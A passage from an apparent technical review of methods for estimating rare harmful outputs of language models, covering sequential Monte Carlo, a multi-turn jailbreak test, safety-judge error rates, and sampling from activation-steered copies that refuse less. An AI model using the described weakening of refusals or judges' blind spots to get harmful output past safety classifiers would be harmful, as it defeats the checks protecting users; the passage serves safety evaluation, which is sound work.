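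Sequential Monte Carlo extends a set of particles step by step and copies the better ones. When engineers use it to track a moving object, each new measurement helps to show which particles are on the right path. A written answer provides no such signal along the way, because it is labeled for harm only once it is complete. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore train a function, called the twist, that gives each unfinished text a positive number. Ideally, this number is proportional to the probability that the text will end in the rare event, which makes a perfect twist the ideal score.

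In its simplest form, with the original model writing every token, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with equal particles that contain only the prompt, and give the prompt a twist of 1.
2. Let the model add a token to each particle. Give the particle a weight equal to its new twist divided by its old one.
3. Record the average weight. Then draw a new set of particles in proportion to their weights and make the weights equal again.
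4. Repeat until the texts are complete. At the last step, replace the new twist with 1 if the text is in the rare event and 0 if it isn't.
5. Multiply all the recorded averages together to get the estimate.

If a new sentence raises an answer's twist from 0.002 to 0.02, the answer gets about ten times as many copies as one whose twist stayed the same. The ratios along any finished answer multiply to

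(ψ₁/1) × (ψ₂/ψ₁) × … × (final test/ψₜ₋₁) = final test

where ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on are the twists after each token and t is the number of tokens. The twists cancel, so any positive twist gives the right answer on average. The algorithm can also use a changed model that produces the rare event more often. It then multiplies each weight by the token's original probability divided by its changed probability.

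The algorithm needs the twist only up to a constant factor, so Fan and colleagues can use an ordinary classifier as the twist in their physical simulations. They train it to tell states that lead to the rare event from typical states, so its output shows how much more likely one state is than another to lead to the event. The classifier could also give the rare-event probability directly, with no further simulation, but that estimate would have no error bar and would be biased if the classifier's probabilities were wrong. Using the classifier as a twist avoids both problems, and Fan and colleagues can even amplify the differences between its outputs when they are too small.

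Training a twist for text is harder. Training raises the twist on beginnings of texts that end in the rare event and lowers it on beginnings that the current twist favours. This requires texts that end in the rare event, or a good approximation to them, but sampling with an untrained twist hardly ever produces any. Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, which Zixuan Liu and three of the same co-authors proposed in August 2026, therefore trains the twist on a series of progressively rarer events. The first event is common enough to provide examples, and each trained twist helps to find examples for the next. Errors can also carry over from one event to the next, because a twist that has learned to favour one route to harm will supply few examples of the others. The published comparisons with Weighted Ensemble used twisted SMC without such a series.

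*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant of twisted SMC on ten events defined by tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. On average, it was 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. As in the story test, the benefit of the learned guide did not make up for the computation it required.

### Rewriting finished stories

Splitting can also work on whole texts by having the model rewrite their endings. A related method replaces the levels with a gradual preference. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrowed this approach from statistical physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They studied TinyStories-8M, an even smaller relative of the story model above, with the same rhinoceros prompt and 100 new tokens per story.

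One of their rare events is a story that is very hard to read. They measured this with the automated readability index, a standard formula that estimates the age or school level a reader needs:

index = 4.71 × (characters/words) + 0.5 × (words/sentences) − 21.43

Dorman and colleagues used the index both to guide the sampling and to define the events. Their method also allows a guide that takes less compute and only correlates with the property of interest, but they did not test one. Their results are therefore evidence about how the method performs with an exact score, not with a bad guide.

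The sampler makes difficult stories more common by giving each story a probability proportional to

ordinary probability × e^(b × index)

where b is the strength of the preference. At each step, a technique called transition path sampling cuts the current story at a random token and has the model write a new ending. If the new story has a higher index and b is positive, the sampler always accepts it. If the index falls by d, the sampler accepts the change with probability e^(−bd). With b = 1, for example, it accepts a fall of two points about 14% of the time. Subset simulation would reject any story below the current level, but this sampler can go back to easier stories and then try a different route.

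Dorman and colleagues increased b through ten values, with 40,000 steps at each, and did the same with negative values to find unusually easy stories. To recover the original probabilities, they had to correct for how strongly each b distorts the distribution, which requires Z(b), the average of e^(b × index) over ordinary stories. For a small change from b to c, the ratio Z(c)/Z(b) is easy to estimate because it is the average of e^((c − b) × index) over the stories sampled at b. Multiplying these ratios, starting from b = 0, gives Z(b) for the extreme values, much as splitting multiplies conditional probabilities. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a method from computational chemistry, does this with all the samples at once and gives each story its final weight.

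The calculation for each measure used roughly 400 million generated tokens. Direct sampling with about the same number of tokens produced 4.2 million stories. In the tails, it left many ranges of the index empty, while the new method reached probability densities several orders of magnitude lower and had much narrower relative error bars. Results were similar for the second measure, the probability that the model assigns to its own story. The new endings averaged 50 tokens, so each step required only half as many tokens as a new story.

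Weighted Ensemble is exactly unbiased, but this method's estimates approach the true values only as the Markov chains get longer. Dorman and colleagues checked for bias by repeating the calculation using only the first half of each chain. Most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly their full value, so the researchers describe those as probably of the right order of magnitude. The changes were often about as large as the error bars, so longer chains would help more than additional ones.

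They computed the error bars by resampling whole chains and repeating the analysis 100 times. They also discarded the first tenth of the samples at each value of b, and all samples from values where the chains disagreed too much. These checks compare the chains only with each other, so they cannot reveal a type of difficult story that every chain missed.

The hardest stories were repetitive text rather than sophisticated prose. One was about a friend named "Trurururu", whose name and surroundings turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. Such a string counts as one very long word. A text of 40 four-letter words in ten-word sentences has an index of 2.4, and adding one 120-letter word raises it to about 16. The model also gave many of these stories a fairly high probability, though nothing like them appeared in its training data.

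Text like "rurururu" is hard to read, so the index's rating is correct in a sense, but a developer worried about difficult language would hardly have these stories in mind. A score to guide sampling is harder to build for harm. Dorman and colleagues note that many properties of interest are zero for almost every text, which gives the sampler nothing to follow. An analyst then has to construct a smoother substitute, such as a learned reward model, whose value rises before the property itself appears.

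## When a classifier decides what counts as harmful

A learned score can define failure as well as guide the sampling. In SCARCE, Wang and colleagues run subset simulation on a score fitted to labelled examples and count an output as a failure if its score passes a final threshold. Their estimate therefore depends on the correction for the score's precision and recall.

### A score built from examples

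SCARCE starts with examples that already have labels, some of them failures and the rest normal. A neural network turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. If the failures gather in one region of this space, a geometric formula can measure how close a new input lies to them. Wang and colleagues tried several formulas, including:

- position along the line from the centre of the normal examples to the centre of the failures, or along a rotated version of that line
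- distance from the centre of the failures, with less weight on directions in which the failures vary widely (the Mahalanobis distance)
- position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most (the first principal component)
- the output of a simple classifier trained to separate the two groups

The rest is ordinary subset simulation with quantile levels. For text, Wang and colleagues then multiply the result by precision/recall.

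### Handwritten digits

The first test used a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It measured how often a random change to an image altered the classifier's label. The reference rates, estimated from one million random changes per image, averaged about 4 in 1,000. Wang and colleagues compared 13 scores on 50 images and tested the best five on 100 others. These five had average absolute errors of 1.1 to 1.5 in 100,000. Ordinary subset simulation had an average error of 5.7 in 1,000, and its average estimate was 2.4 times the average reference rate.

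The errors differ by a factor of 400 to 500, but much of that gap probably comes from a poor baseline. The ordinary version used settings from a study of a different problem, and Wang and colleagues themselves blame a badly placed threshold. Webb and colleagues had already used splitting with an exact score to match direct sampling on handwritten digits. Splitting is also unnecessary for an event this common. SCARCE made 661,000 to 715,000 queries per image, and direct sampling with the same number would measure a rate of 4 in 1,000 to within about 2%.

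### The jailbreak test

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets around a model's safety training. In the second test, one language model tried to jailbreak another, Llama-3.1-8B, by rewriting its requests over as many as 20 turns. An answer counted as harmful if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, gave it a probability above 0.80 of being unsafe. The embeddings also came from the classifier's internal representations.

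The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. To make the event rare, Wang and colleagues multiplied this rate by an assumed share of hostile users, between one in ten and one in 1,000. The smallest share gives rates of about 5 to 25 in 100,000. But because the share is assumed, only the success rate has to be estimated, and direct sampling can measure a rate of 5% to within 10% of its value from 1,900 attacks. We therefore learn little from this test about harmful answers that a model gives to only one attack in 100,000.

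The best score, the first principal component, gave estimates that differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, while the references' own uncertainty averaged ±27.9%. Wang and colleagues present this as agreement within the references' uncertainty, but it is closer than independent measurements should be. If ±27.9% is a 95% interval, even a perfect estimate would typically differ from such a reference by about 11%. Most likely, the references and the correction came from the same labelled conversations. If so, they share the same sampling errors, and multiplying by precision/recall brings those errors back into the estimate.

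The choice of score mattered far more than the number of samples:

| Score | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 2.6% |
| Line between the two centres | 2.8% |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | 17% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57% |
| Logistic regression | 115% |
| Line between the centres, rotated by 90° | 4,000% |

The rotated line had been the most accurate score on the digits. Logistic regression gave poor estimates, even though it separated the labelled groups better than any other score, as measured by Cohen's d. With the Mahalanobis distance, the estimates stayed at about 70% of the reference whether the run used 20,000 samples or 500,000.

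Wang and colleagues found the best score by comparing the candidates with the references, which a developer measuring an unknown rate would not have. They also propose a rule that needs only the distributions of scores among harmful and harmless examples. It ranked the six scores in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but six scores are too few to establish the rule, and the bootstrap interval for the correlation runs from 0 to 1.

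### What the correction needs

Most of the error comes from harmless conversations that score above the threshold. Let η be the share of hostile users, b the share of harmless conversations above the threshold and h the share of attacks above it. If the correction comes from attacks alone, the relative overestimate is

(1 − η)/η × b/h

If one user in 1,000 is hostile and harmless conversations are a thousandth as likely as attacks to pass the threshold, false positives double the estimate. If one user in a million is hostile, keeping the error below 10% requires harmless conversations to be less than a ten-millionth as likely as attacks to pass.

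The correction also did not carry over to a second type of attack. That attack succeeded 7.6% of the time, so with one hostile user in 1,000, the rate to be estimated was 7.6 in 100,000. Using precision and recall from the first attack, SCARCE estimated 4.4 in 100,000, about 42% too low. After Wang and colleagues remeasured precision and recall on the new attack, the error fell to 2.93%.

Refitting requires labelled conversations from the new attack. Anyone who has a representative set of those can count the harmful ones and multiply their share, 7.6%, by one in 1,000 to get the target without subset simulation. SCARCE would save work if precision and recall measured on one attack held for others, but in this test they didn't.

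Llama Guard 3 supplied both the embeddings and the labels, and no person checked them. The 2.6% therefore measures agreement with Llama Guard 3's labels, including the ones it gets wrong.

### A floor under the true rate

Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee about their estimates. Write P for the true probability of a score above the threshold and P̂ for the estimate. If the ratio P̂/P averages at most 1, it can reach 20 in at most one run in 20, since otherwise those runs alone would bring the average above 1. Ville's inequality extends this argument to all the levels of a run at once. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

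P̂ ≤ P/δ at every level

The inequality rearranges to P ≥ δP̂, which is a lower bound on the true failure probability, but an appendix to the paper describes the estimate as a valid upper bound. At 95% confidence, an estimate of one in 100,000 shows that the true rate is at least one in two million, but it does not rule out a true rate of one in 100. Even a method that always returned zero would satisfy the guarantee.

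A safety case needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the truth. The average of P̂/P cannot provide that limit, because even an unbiased estimate can show apparent bias. The upward bias of quantile levels also weakens the guarantee slightly. The guarantee assumes that precision and recall are exact, so it does not cover an error in the correction.

### How often judges are wrong

Several recent studies have compared automated judges with human readers. The most detailed breakdown by type of harm comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI. Members of FAR.AI's red team read 600 responses to dangerous requests. The study's automated evaluator flags a response only if it passes three separate checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful content.

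| Type of harm | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 | 5 of 44 (11%) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 14 of 52 (27%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| All | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |

The sample for each type of harm is small, so the estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for the share of missed biological harm runs from 23% to 46%. Second readers blindly reviewed the 84 responses on which the evaluator and the first reader disagreed, and they sided with the evaluator on 18. The figures include these second readings. Nobody reread the responses on which the evaluator and the first reader had agreed, so the procedure could lower the measured error but not raise it.

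The way Timm and colleagues sampled responses also affects the rates. For the two models that attacks often broke, they chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. People found 188 of the 194 flagged responses harmful, and 58 of the 206 unflagged ones, so the evaluator missed 24% of the harmful responses in this sample. If it flags only 10% of all responses to such attacks, the unflagged ones should get nine times the total weight of the flagged ones, and the share of harmful responses it misses rises to about 72%.

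Other judges make the opposite mistake and flag safe responses as unsafe. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, the judge flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested four judges on human-rights questions. Three missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, one of them by about twenty to one. The fourth, ChatGPT, raised false alarms more often than it missed violations.

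Published error rates can also use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, but both are shares of all 270 responses that people checked. Its reported precision and agreement imply that the judge flagged about 13% of the harmless responses and missed about 13% of the harmful ones.

Judges do much worse on answers that another judge has already flagged as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels on answers from models under attack. People had labeled only answers that a fifth judge had flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Their accuracy is probably much higher on ordinary outputs,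 where plain refusals are more common. But splitting also selects outputs that a score rates as harmful, so the top levels of a run may resemble this difficult sample more than an ordinary test set.

One of the attacks in that study draws many answers and keeps the one that a judge rates as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision, because many of the answers it found were ones the judge had wrongly labelled harmful. Using several judges did not reliably prevent such errors, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong label.

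*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six LLM judges gave a response the same verdict after it was translated into other languages. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the five judges with a value in both categories, alpha for safety verdicts was 0.37 to 0.80 on violence and crime, but 0.09 to 0.58 on advice in fields such as finance. Alpha measures only consistency, so a judge with a high value can still be wrong.

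The judge with an alpha of 0.09 gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time because it gave nearly every response the same label. Plain agreement with human labels is equally uninformative about rare harm, because at a harm rate of one in 100,000, a judge that never flags anything is correct 99.999% of the time.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful, and a judge catches 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among ten million outputs, the judge flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of its flags are false, and the flagged rate is about 100 times the true rate. With the 2.3% false-positive rate that Timm and colleagues measured, the judge would produce about 230,000 false flags.

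*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, states the general rule. It can be written with odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

odds that a flag is right = odds of harm × recall / false-positive rate

If one output in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier's recall must be about 100,000 times its false-positive rate for half its flags to be correct. A classifier with 80% recall could wrongly flag only one in 125,000 harmless outputs.

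A detector can score well on a standard test and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its flags would be right if 2% of cases were attacks, and 0.4% if one in 1,000 were. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of flags were right when the harmless cases were ordinary, and 3.9% when they were chosen to resemble attacks.

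Timm and colleagues' sample included 200 randomly selected responses from two models against which attacks rarely succeeded. The evaluator flagged two of these responses as harmful, but both were harmless.

### Correcting for known error rates

A judge's flags come from harmful outputs that it catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, this gives

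flagged rate = recall × harm rate + false-positive rate × (1 − harm rate)

Solving for the harm rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

harm rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With exact error rates, the correction works at any harm rate. In the example above, the flagged rate is 0.1008%, and the formula returns the true rate of one in 100,000. But the result depends on the small difference between the flagged rate and the false-positive rate, so a small measurement error can change it greatly. Measuring the false-positive rate as 0.09% instead of 0.1% makes the corrected rate 13.5 times the true rate, and measuring it as 0.11% makes the corrected rate negative.

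To estimate the harm rate within 10%, people would have to label about 1.6 billion harmless outputs to measure the judge's false-positive rate precisely enough. Without the judge, they could read ordinary outputs until they found 100 harmful ones, which would take only about 10 million outputs. For a judge with 80% recall, the correction can save human labels only if the false-positive rate is below about two-thirds of the harm rate.

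The same weakness appears in studies of much more common errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalogue of films were negative because the estimate of the false-alarm rate depended on only three human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier that was right on 91 of 94 negative cases, so the corrected rate is zero whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2% of cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, so there were no flags for the formula to correct.

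*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates, and a way to allocate human labels that makes the interval narrower. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range when fitting the failure rate. But for this to be useful when the failure rate is one in 100,000, the range for the false-positive rate would have to be only a few millionths wide.

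All of these corrections also require error rates that hold for the outputs under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of labels for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a reason to doubt that assumption. One judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests but on 58% of those from a larger model.

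### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption. People label a random sample of the outputs under test, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the additive correction that engineers use to combine a fast simulation with an accurate one. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the two judge rates have the same average. The human labels serve as the ground truth, and the sample must be random or have known weights.

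For rare harm, the method is safe but saves little work. Even with unlimited judge labels and the best λ, it reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of only about precision × recall. In the running example this is 0.8% × 80%, or about 0.6%, so people would still have to read more than 9.9 million outputs. With λ = 1, the judge's false alarms would add so much noise that people would have to read about a billion. A judge with 90% precision and 80% recall would reduce the number to 2.8 million.

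### Human labels at each level

People can learn more from the same effort by reading only flagged outputs instead of a random sample. In the running example, about 12,600 flagged outputs would contain 100 harmful ones, which is enough to measure precision to within 10% of its value. *Dear Algo* (2026) notes in an audit of a recommendation system that measuring recall requires labels from the unflagged outputs, but measuring precision does not.

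*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows how many harmful outputs can go unflagged. It applied two judges, Granite Guardian and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, to the same 12 million answers from a small model under attack. Granite flagged 4.4% of them and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. People then read 500 answers from a separate set of about four million, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The last column of the table is each group's size multiplied by the share of the answers read that people considered harmful, excluding answers they were unsure about.

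| Judges' verdict | Answers | Harmful among those read | Estimated harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 5,092 | 84 of 96 | 4,500 |
| Only Granite, 20 hardest prompts | 2,893 | 2 of 97 | 60 |
| Only Granite, other prompts | 166,159 | 11 of 90 | 20,300 |
| Only HarmBench | 6,118 | 61 of 84 | 4,400 |
| Neither flagged | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 | 119,000 |

About 80% of the estimated harmful answers are in the group that neither judge flagged. The 95% interval for the share of that group that is harmful runs from about 1% to 9%, and even the low end gives more harmful answers than all the flagged groups together. Granite caught 85% of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, but only an estimated 17% of all harmful answers once the unflagged group is included.

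The levels of a splitting run provide similar groups by dividing the outputs into bands of known probability. Suppose a run has five levels that each keep a tenth of the outputs, and people read 200 outputs from each band. For a band where they find no harmful outputs, the table shows the usual 95% upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5%, multiplied by the band's probability.

| Band | Share of all outputs | Harmful among 200 read | Estimated contribution to harm | Upper limit if none found |
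|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above level 5 | 0.00001 | 160 | 0.8 in 100,000 | |
| Levels 4 to 5 | 0.00009 | 20 | 0.9 in 100,000 | |
| Levels 3 to 4 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| Levels 2 to 3 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 | 14 in 100,000 |
| Levels 1 to 2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 135 in 100,000 |
| Below level 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1,350 in 100,000 |

Based on the labels, precision above level 5 is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 85%. The estimated harm rate across all bands is 1.7 in 100,000, so the last level appears to have a recall of 47%. The sample below level 1 contained no outputs labeled harmful, but it is still consistent with a harm rate of more than one in 100, in which case recall would be below 0.1%.

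Reading more outputs from the top bands cannot close this gap. To bound the probability of a harmful output below level 1 at one in 100,000, people would have to read 270,000 outputs from that band and find none harmful. Without any score, they would have to read 300,000 for the same bound. The levels therefore save a lot of reading when measuring harmful outputs that score high, but little when ruling out harmful outputs that score low.

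Auditors can still divide a fixed number of labels sensibly. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of face recognition, took 10 cases from each of six score bands, then 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the threshold, where precision was expected to be lowest. That is a good plan for measuring precision, but for estimating the total number of harmful outputs, the largest band usually matters most. In an audit of database questions, *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) found that three-quarters of the variance came from cases that the automated check had never examined. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) describes how to weight the labels. If people read n of the N outputs in a group, each one they read counts N/n times.

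The 200 outputs from the top band of a splitting run may come from only a few openings, so an analyst should resample whole families of related outputs when computing error bars.

Large weights also magnify human labeling errors. In *Escaping Alignment*, each label in the unflagged group represents about 40,000 answers, so the estimate of 119,000 depends on three labels. Timm and colleagues' first readers marked five of the 200 randomly chosen responses as harmful, and a blind second reading reversed all five. The same error rate below level 1 would add more than 2 percentage points to the estimated harm rate, over 1,000 times the estimate from the top two bands. At least two people should read every apparently harmful output from a low band, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's.

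## Estimates that use no graded score

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *PosteriorBench* that most unwanted behaviours, such as an AI agent trying to break into a website or an answer containing a slur, are binary, with no intermediate stages for a search to follow. Anyone who wants a graded score must design one carefully for each behaviour. A method that does well with such a score may do much worse on the many behaviours that have none.

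The toxic-story test supports this view. Twisted SMC did worse there than direct sampling, as did Weighted Ensemble when guided only by a classifier's score. A method that needs only a yes-or-no label avoids errors from a poor guiding score, and it works for any behaviour that a judge can recognise.

However, a binary event can still have a graded signal. A story either mentions a goblin or doesn't, but before every word the model computes the probability that "goblin" comes next, which is higher in a story set in a dark forest than in one set in a supermarket. For harm, a judge can give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and the model's internal representations may indicate whether an unfinished answer is likely to become harmful. With the best signals of this kind, Weighted Ensemble needed about half as many samples as direct sampling.

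Neither side's evidence settles whether a graded score helps. Xun and colleagues gave every method only yes-or-no labels and left out methods that need continuous scores, such as the multilevel version of twisted SMC. Their experiments show how hard the problem is without a graded score, but they don't test whether one would help. The evidence for graded scores comes mostly from experiments on toxic children's stories and the appearance of particular words. Nobody in these studies built a score for an agent's attempted break-in, which is a different kind of event.

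Without a graded score, a method that learns only from yes-or-no labels learns nothing about a behaviour until it has found an example. Direct sampling takes about 1/p answers to find one, where p is the probability that an answer shows the behaviour. The main alternatives therefore start from a model that misbehaves more often.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues draw answers from a copy of the model whose internal activations they have altered so that it refuses less. A judge labels each finished answer, and a likelihood ratio corrects for the copy's greater readiness to comply. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) the probability that the copy does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if not. From n answers written by the copy,

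estimate = (1/n) × [h(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₙ)p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

The copy writes the answer x with probability q(x), so x contributes q(x) × h(x)p(x)/q(x) = h(x)p(x) on average. Summing over all possible answers gives the original model's probability of harm. This works only if the copy can write every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the copy gives one half the time, with the same mix of harmful answers. Each harmful answer from the copy then has a weight of 0.0002. A sample of 500 answers from the copy would contain about 250 harmful ones and give an estimate of 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 4.5%. Sampling the original directly would take about five million answers for the same precision.

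A real copy produces a different mix. In the two-route example, open compliance has probability 10⁻⁶ and harmful stories have probability 9 × 10⁻⁶. A copy that has stopped refusing is likely to comply openly and rarely write stories. Suppose it complies openly in half its answers and writes a harmful story in three of every 100,000, with equal weights within each route. Each harmful story then has a weight of 0.3. With 500 answers per run, about 98.5% of runs contain no harmful story and give an estimate near 10⁻⁶, ten times too low. The other 1.5% give about 6 × 10⁻⁴. The average over runs is correct, but a typical run shows the same apparent bias as splitting with a poor guide.

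Weights are less stable for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original is 5% more likely than the copy to write each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the original model's token probabilities into the copy's. With a blend of one half, no token's ratio can exceed 2. They also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens, so every later ratio is exactly 1.

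In their main test, Angell and colleagues used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five open-weight models. They chose one copy of each model using a tenth of the requests, then used that copy for all 313. Estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000, and they report that 500 answers were enough for rates near 10⁻⁴. The 10- to 20-fold saving in answers is the ratio of 10,000 to these smaller sample sizes.

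The reference values are least reliable when harmful answers are rare, which is when the method is most needed. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, a direct estimate from 10,000 answers rests on about one harmful answer and has a relative error of 100%. Angell and colleagues also excluded every request for which direct sampling produced no harmful answer, which removed 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ therefore stays in the comparison only if direct sampling happens to produce a harmful answer, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high.

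Some of the published estimates are far below any reference value. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². If the copy rarely wrote the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 is most likely to give, the true rate could be many times higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was zero, presumably because none of the copy's answers counted as harmful.

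Direct sampling supported the higher estimates. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and drew 100 answers to it from the original model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of the rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests. This confirms that the method can pick out risky wordings, but it doesn't test the estimates of very small rates.

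The approach also worked on two models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts, with 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer. The method may suit these behaviours and refusal because a single change to the activations can make them much more common.

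### Training the copy in steps

Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to build and tune the copy. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* presents a method for events too rare to supply them. It alters the model in small steps, each meant to make the event more frequent, whereas splitting moves samples through levels of a score. A yes-or-no test defines the event, but the training still needs a graded score to guide the search.

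In outline, it works as follows:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current version of the model.
2. For each output, compute a hint S that rises as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain word appears, S is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that word at each position.
3. Compute a penalty R for departing from the original model. At each position, R adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is the average logarithm of their ratio and is zero only if they are identical.
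4. Change the model's weights slightly to raise the average of S − λR, then adjust λ and return to step 1.
5. After 300 rounds, draw new outputs from the final version, apply the yes-or-no test, and correct the result with likelihood ratios.

The estimate uses only the final version, so it doesn't involve a product of conditional probabilities. The penalty keeps training from settling on one easy way to produce the event. If the word appears often but always in the same sentence, all other sentences that contain it will have very large weights.

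The algorithm adjusts λ by measuring how unequal the weights are:

evenness = (w₁ + … + w_B)² / [B × (w₁² + … + w_B²)]

The evenness is 1 when all B weights are equal and 1/B when one weight dominates completely. The rule raises λ when the evenness falls below a target. While fewer than 10% of outputs show the event, the target is 0.005. With 128 outputs, the evenness can't fall below 1/128, or about 0.0078, so in this first phase the rule can only relax the penalty. Later it uses the weights of outputs that show the event, with a target of 0.1. Even then, it can't detect a kind of output that the current version never produces.

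The tests covered 319 events in two models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. In most of them, a chosen token had to appear in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. The researchers could get unusually accurate reference values for these events by adding up the token's probabilities at every position before it first appeared in each ordinary output, then averaging the sums. Every output contributes to this average, even if the token never occurs in it. Using about a million outputs, they estimated a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ to within 1.3%. Counting occurrences in the same outputs would almost certainly have given zero.

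Iterative Unalignment did not use this shortcut, because most events don't allow it. For the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 outputs after training were typically within a factor of 15 of the reference in 95% of repeated runs. For 50-token outputs and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 outputs brought 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, whereas direct sampling would need 92 million. Training used another 38,400 outputs, but even including training, the method took about 1/950 as much computation as direct sampling.

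The benefit was smaller when the event required three words. Including training, the method reduced computation 35-fold for the rarest event with a fixed word order, which had a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, and 11-fold for the rarest event that allowed any order. Training isn't worthwhile for common events. For one ordered event with a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻³, the method took about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling.

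In these tests the hint matched the event almost perfectly. The researchers also used a model trained to produce the word "connect" to estimate the probability of other events. Errors grew both when the event allowed alternative words and when it required additional ones. A hint that is too broad mainly wastes samples, but one that omits some harmful outputs can leave them with very large weights, and the penalty can't restore those outputs to the samples. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the researchers suggest, but did not test, rewarding the delete command alone, since every such failure includes it. For harm in general, finding a hint that covers every way it can occur is the same problem as finding a good guiding score.

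A good hint also needs a method that can use it. The researchers gave the same hint to the story-rewriting method of Dorman and colleagues, with 1.38 times the computation. Three of the five target tokens had probabilities below 10⁻⁵, and the story-rewriting method found no examples of those three. Iterative Unalignment estimated all five probabilities to within a factor of two.

### Extrapolating from models that fail often

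Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, measure how often a series of less safe models fail and extend the trend to the original. They mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses:

mixed logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × less safe logits

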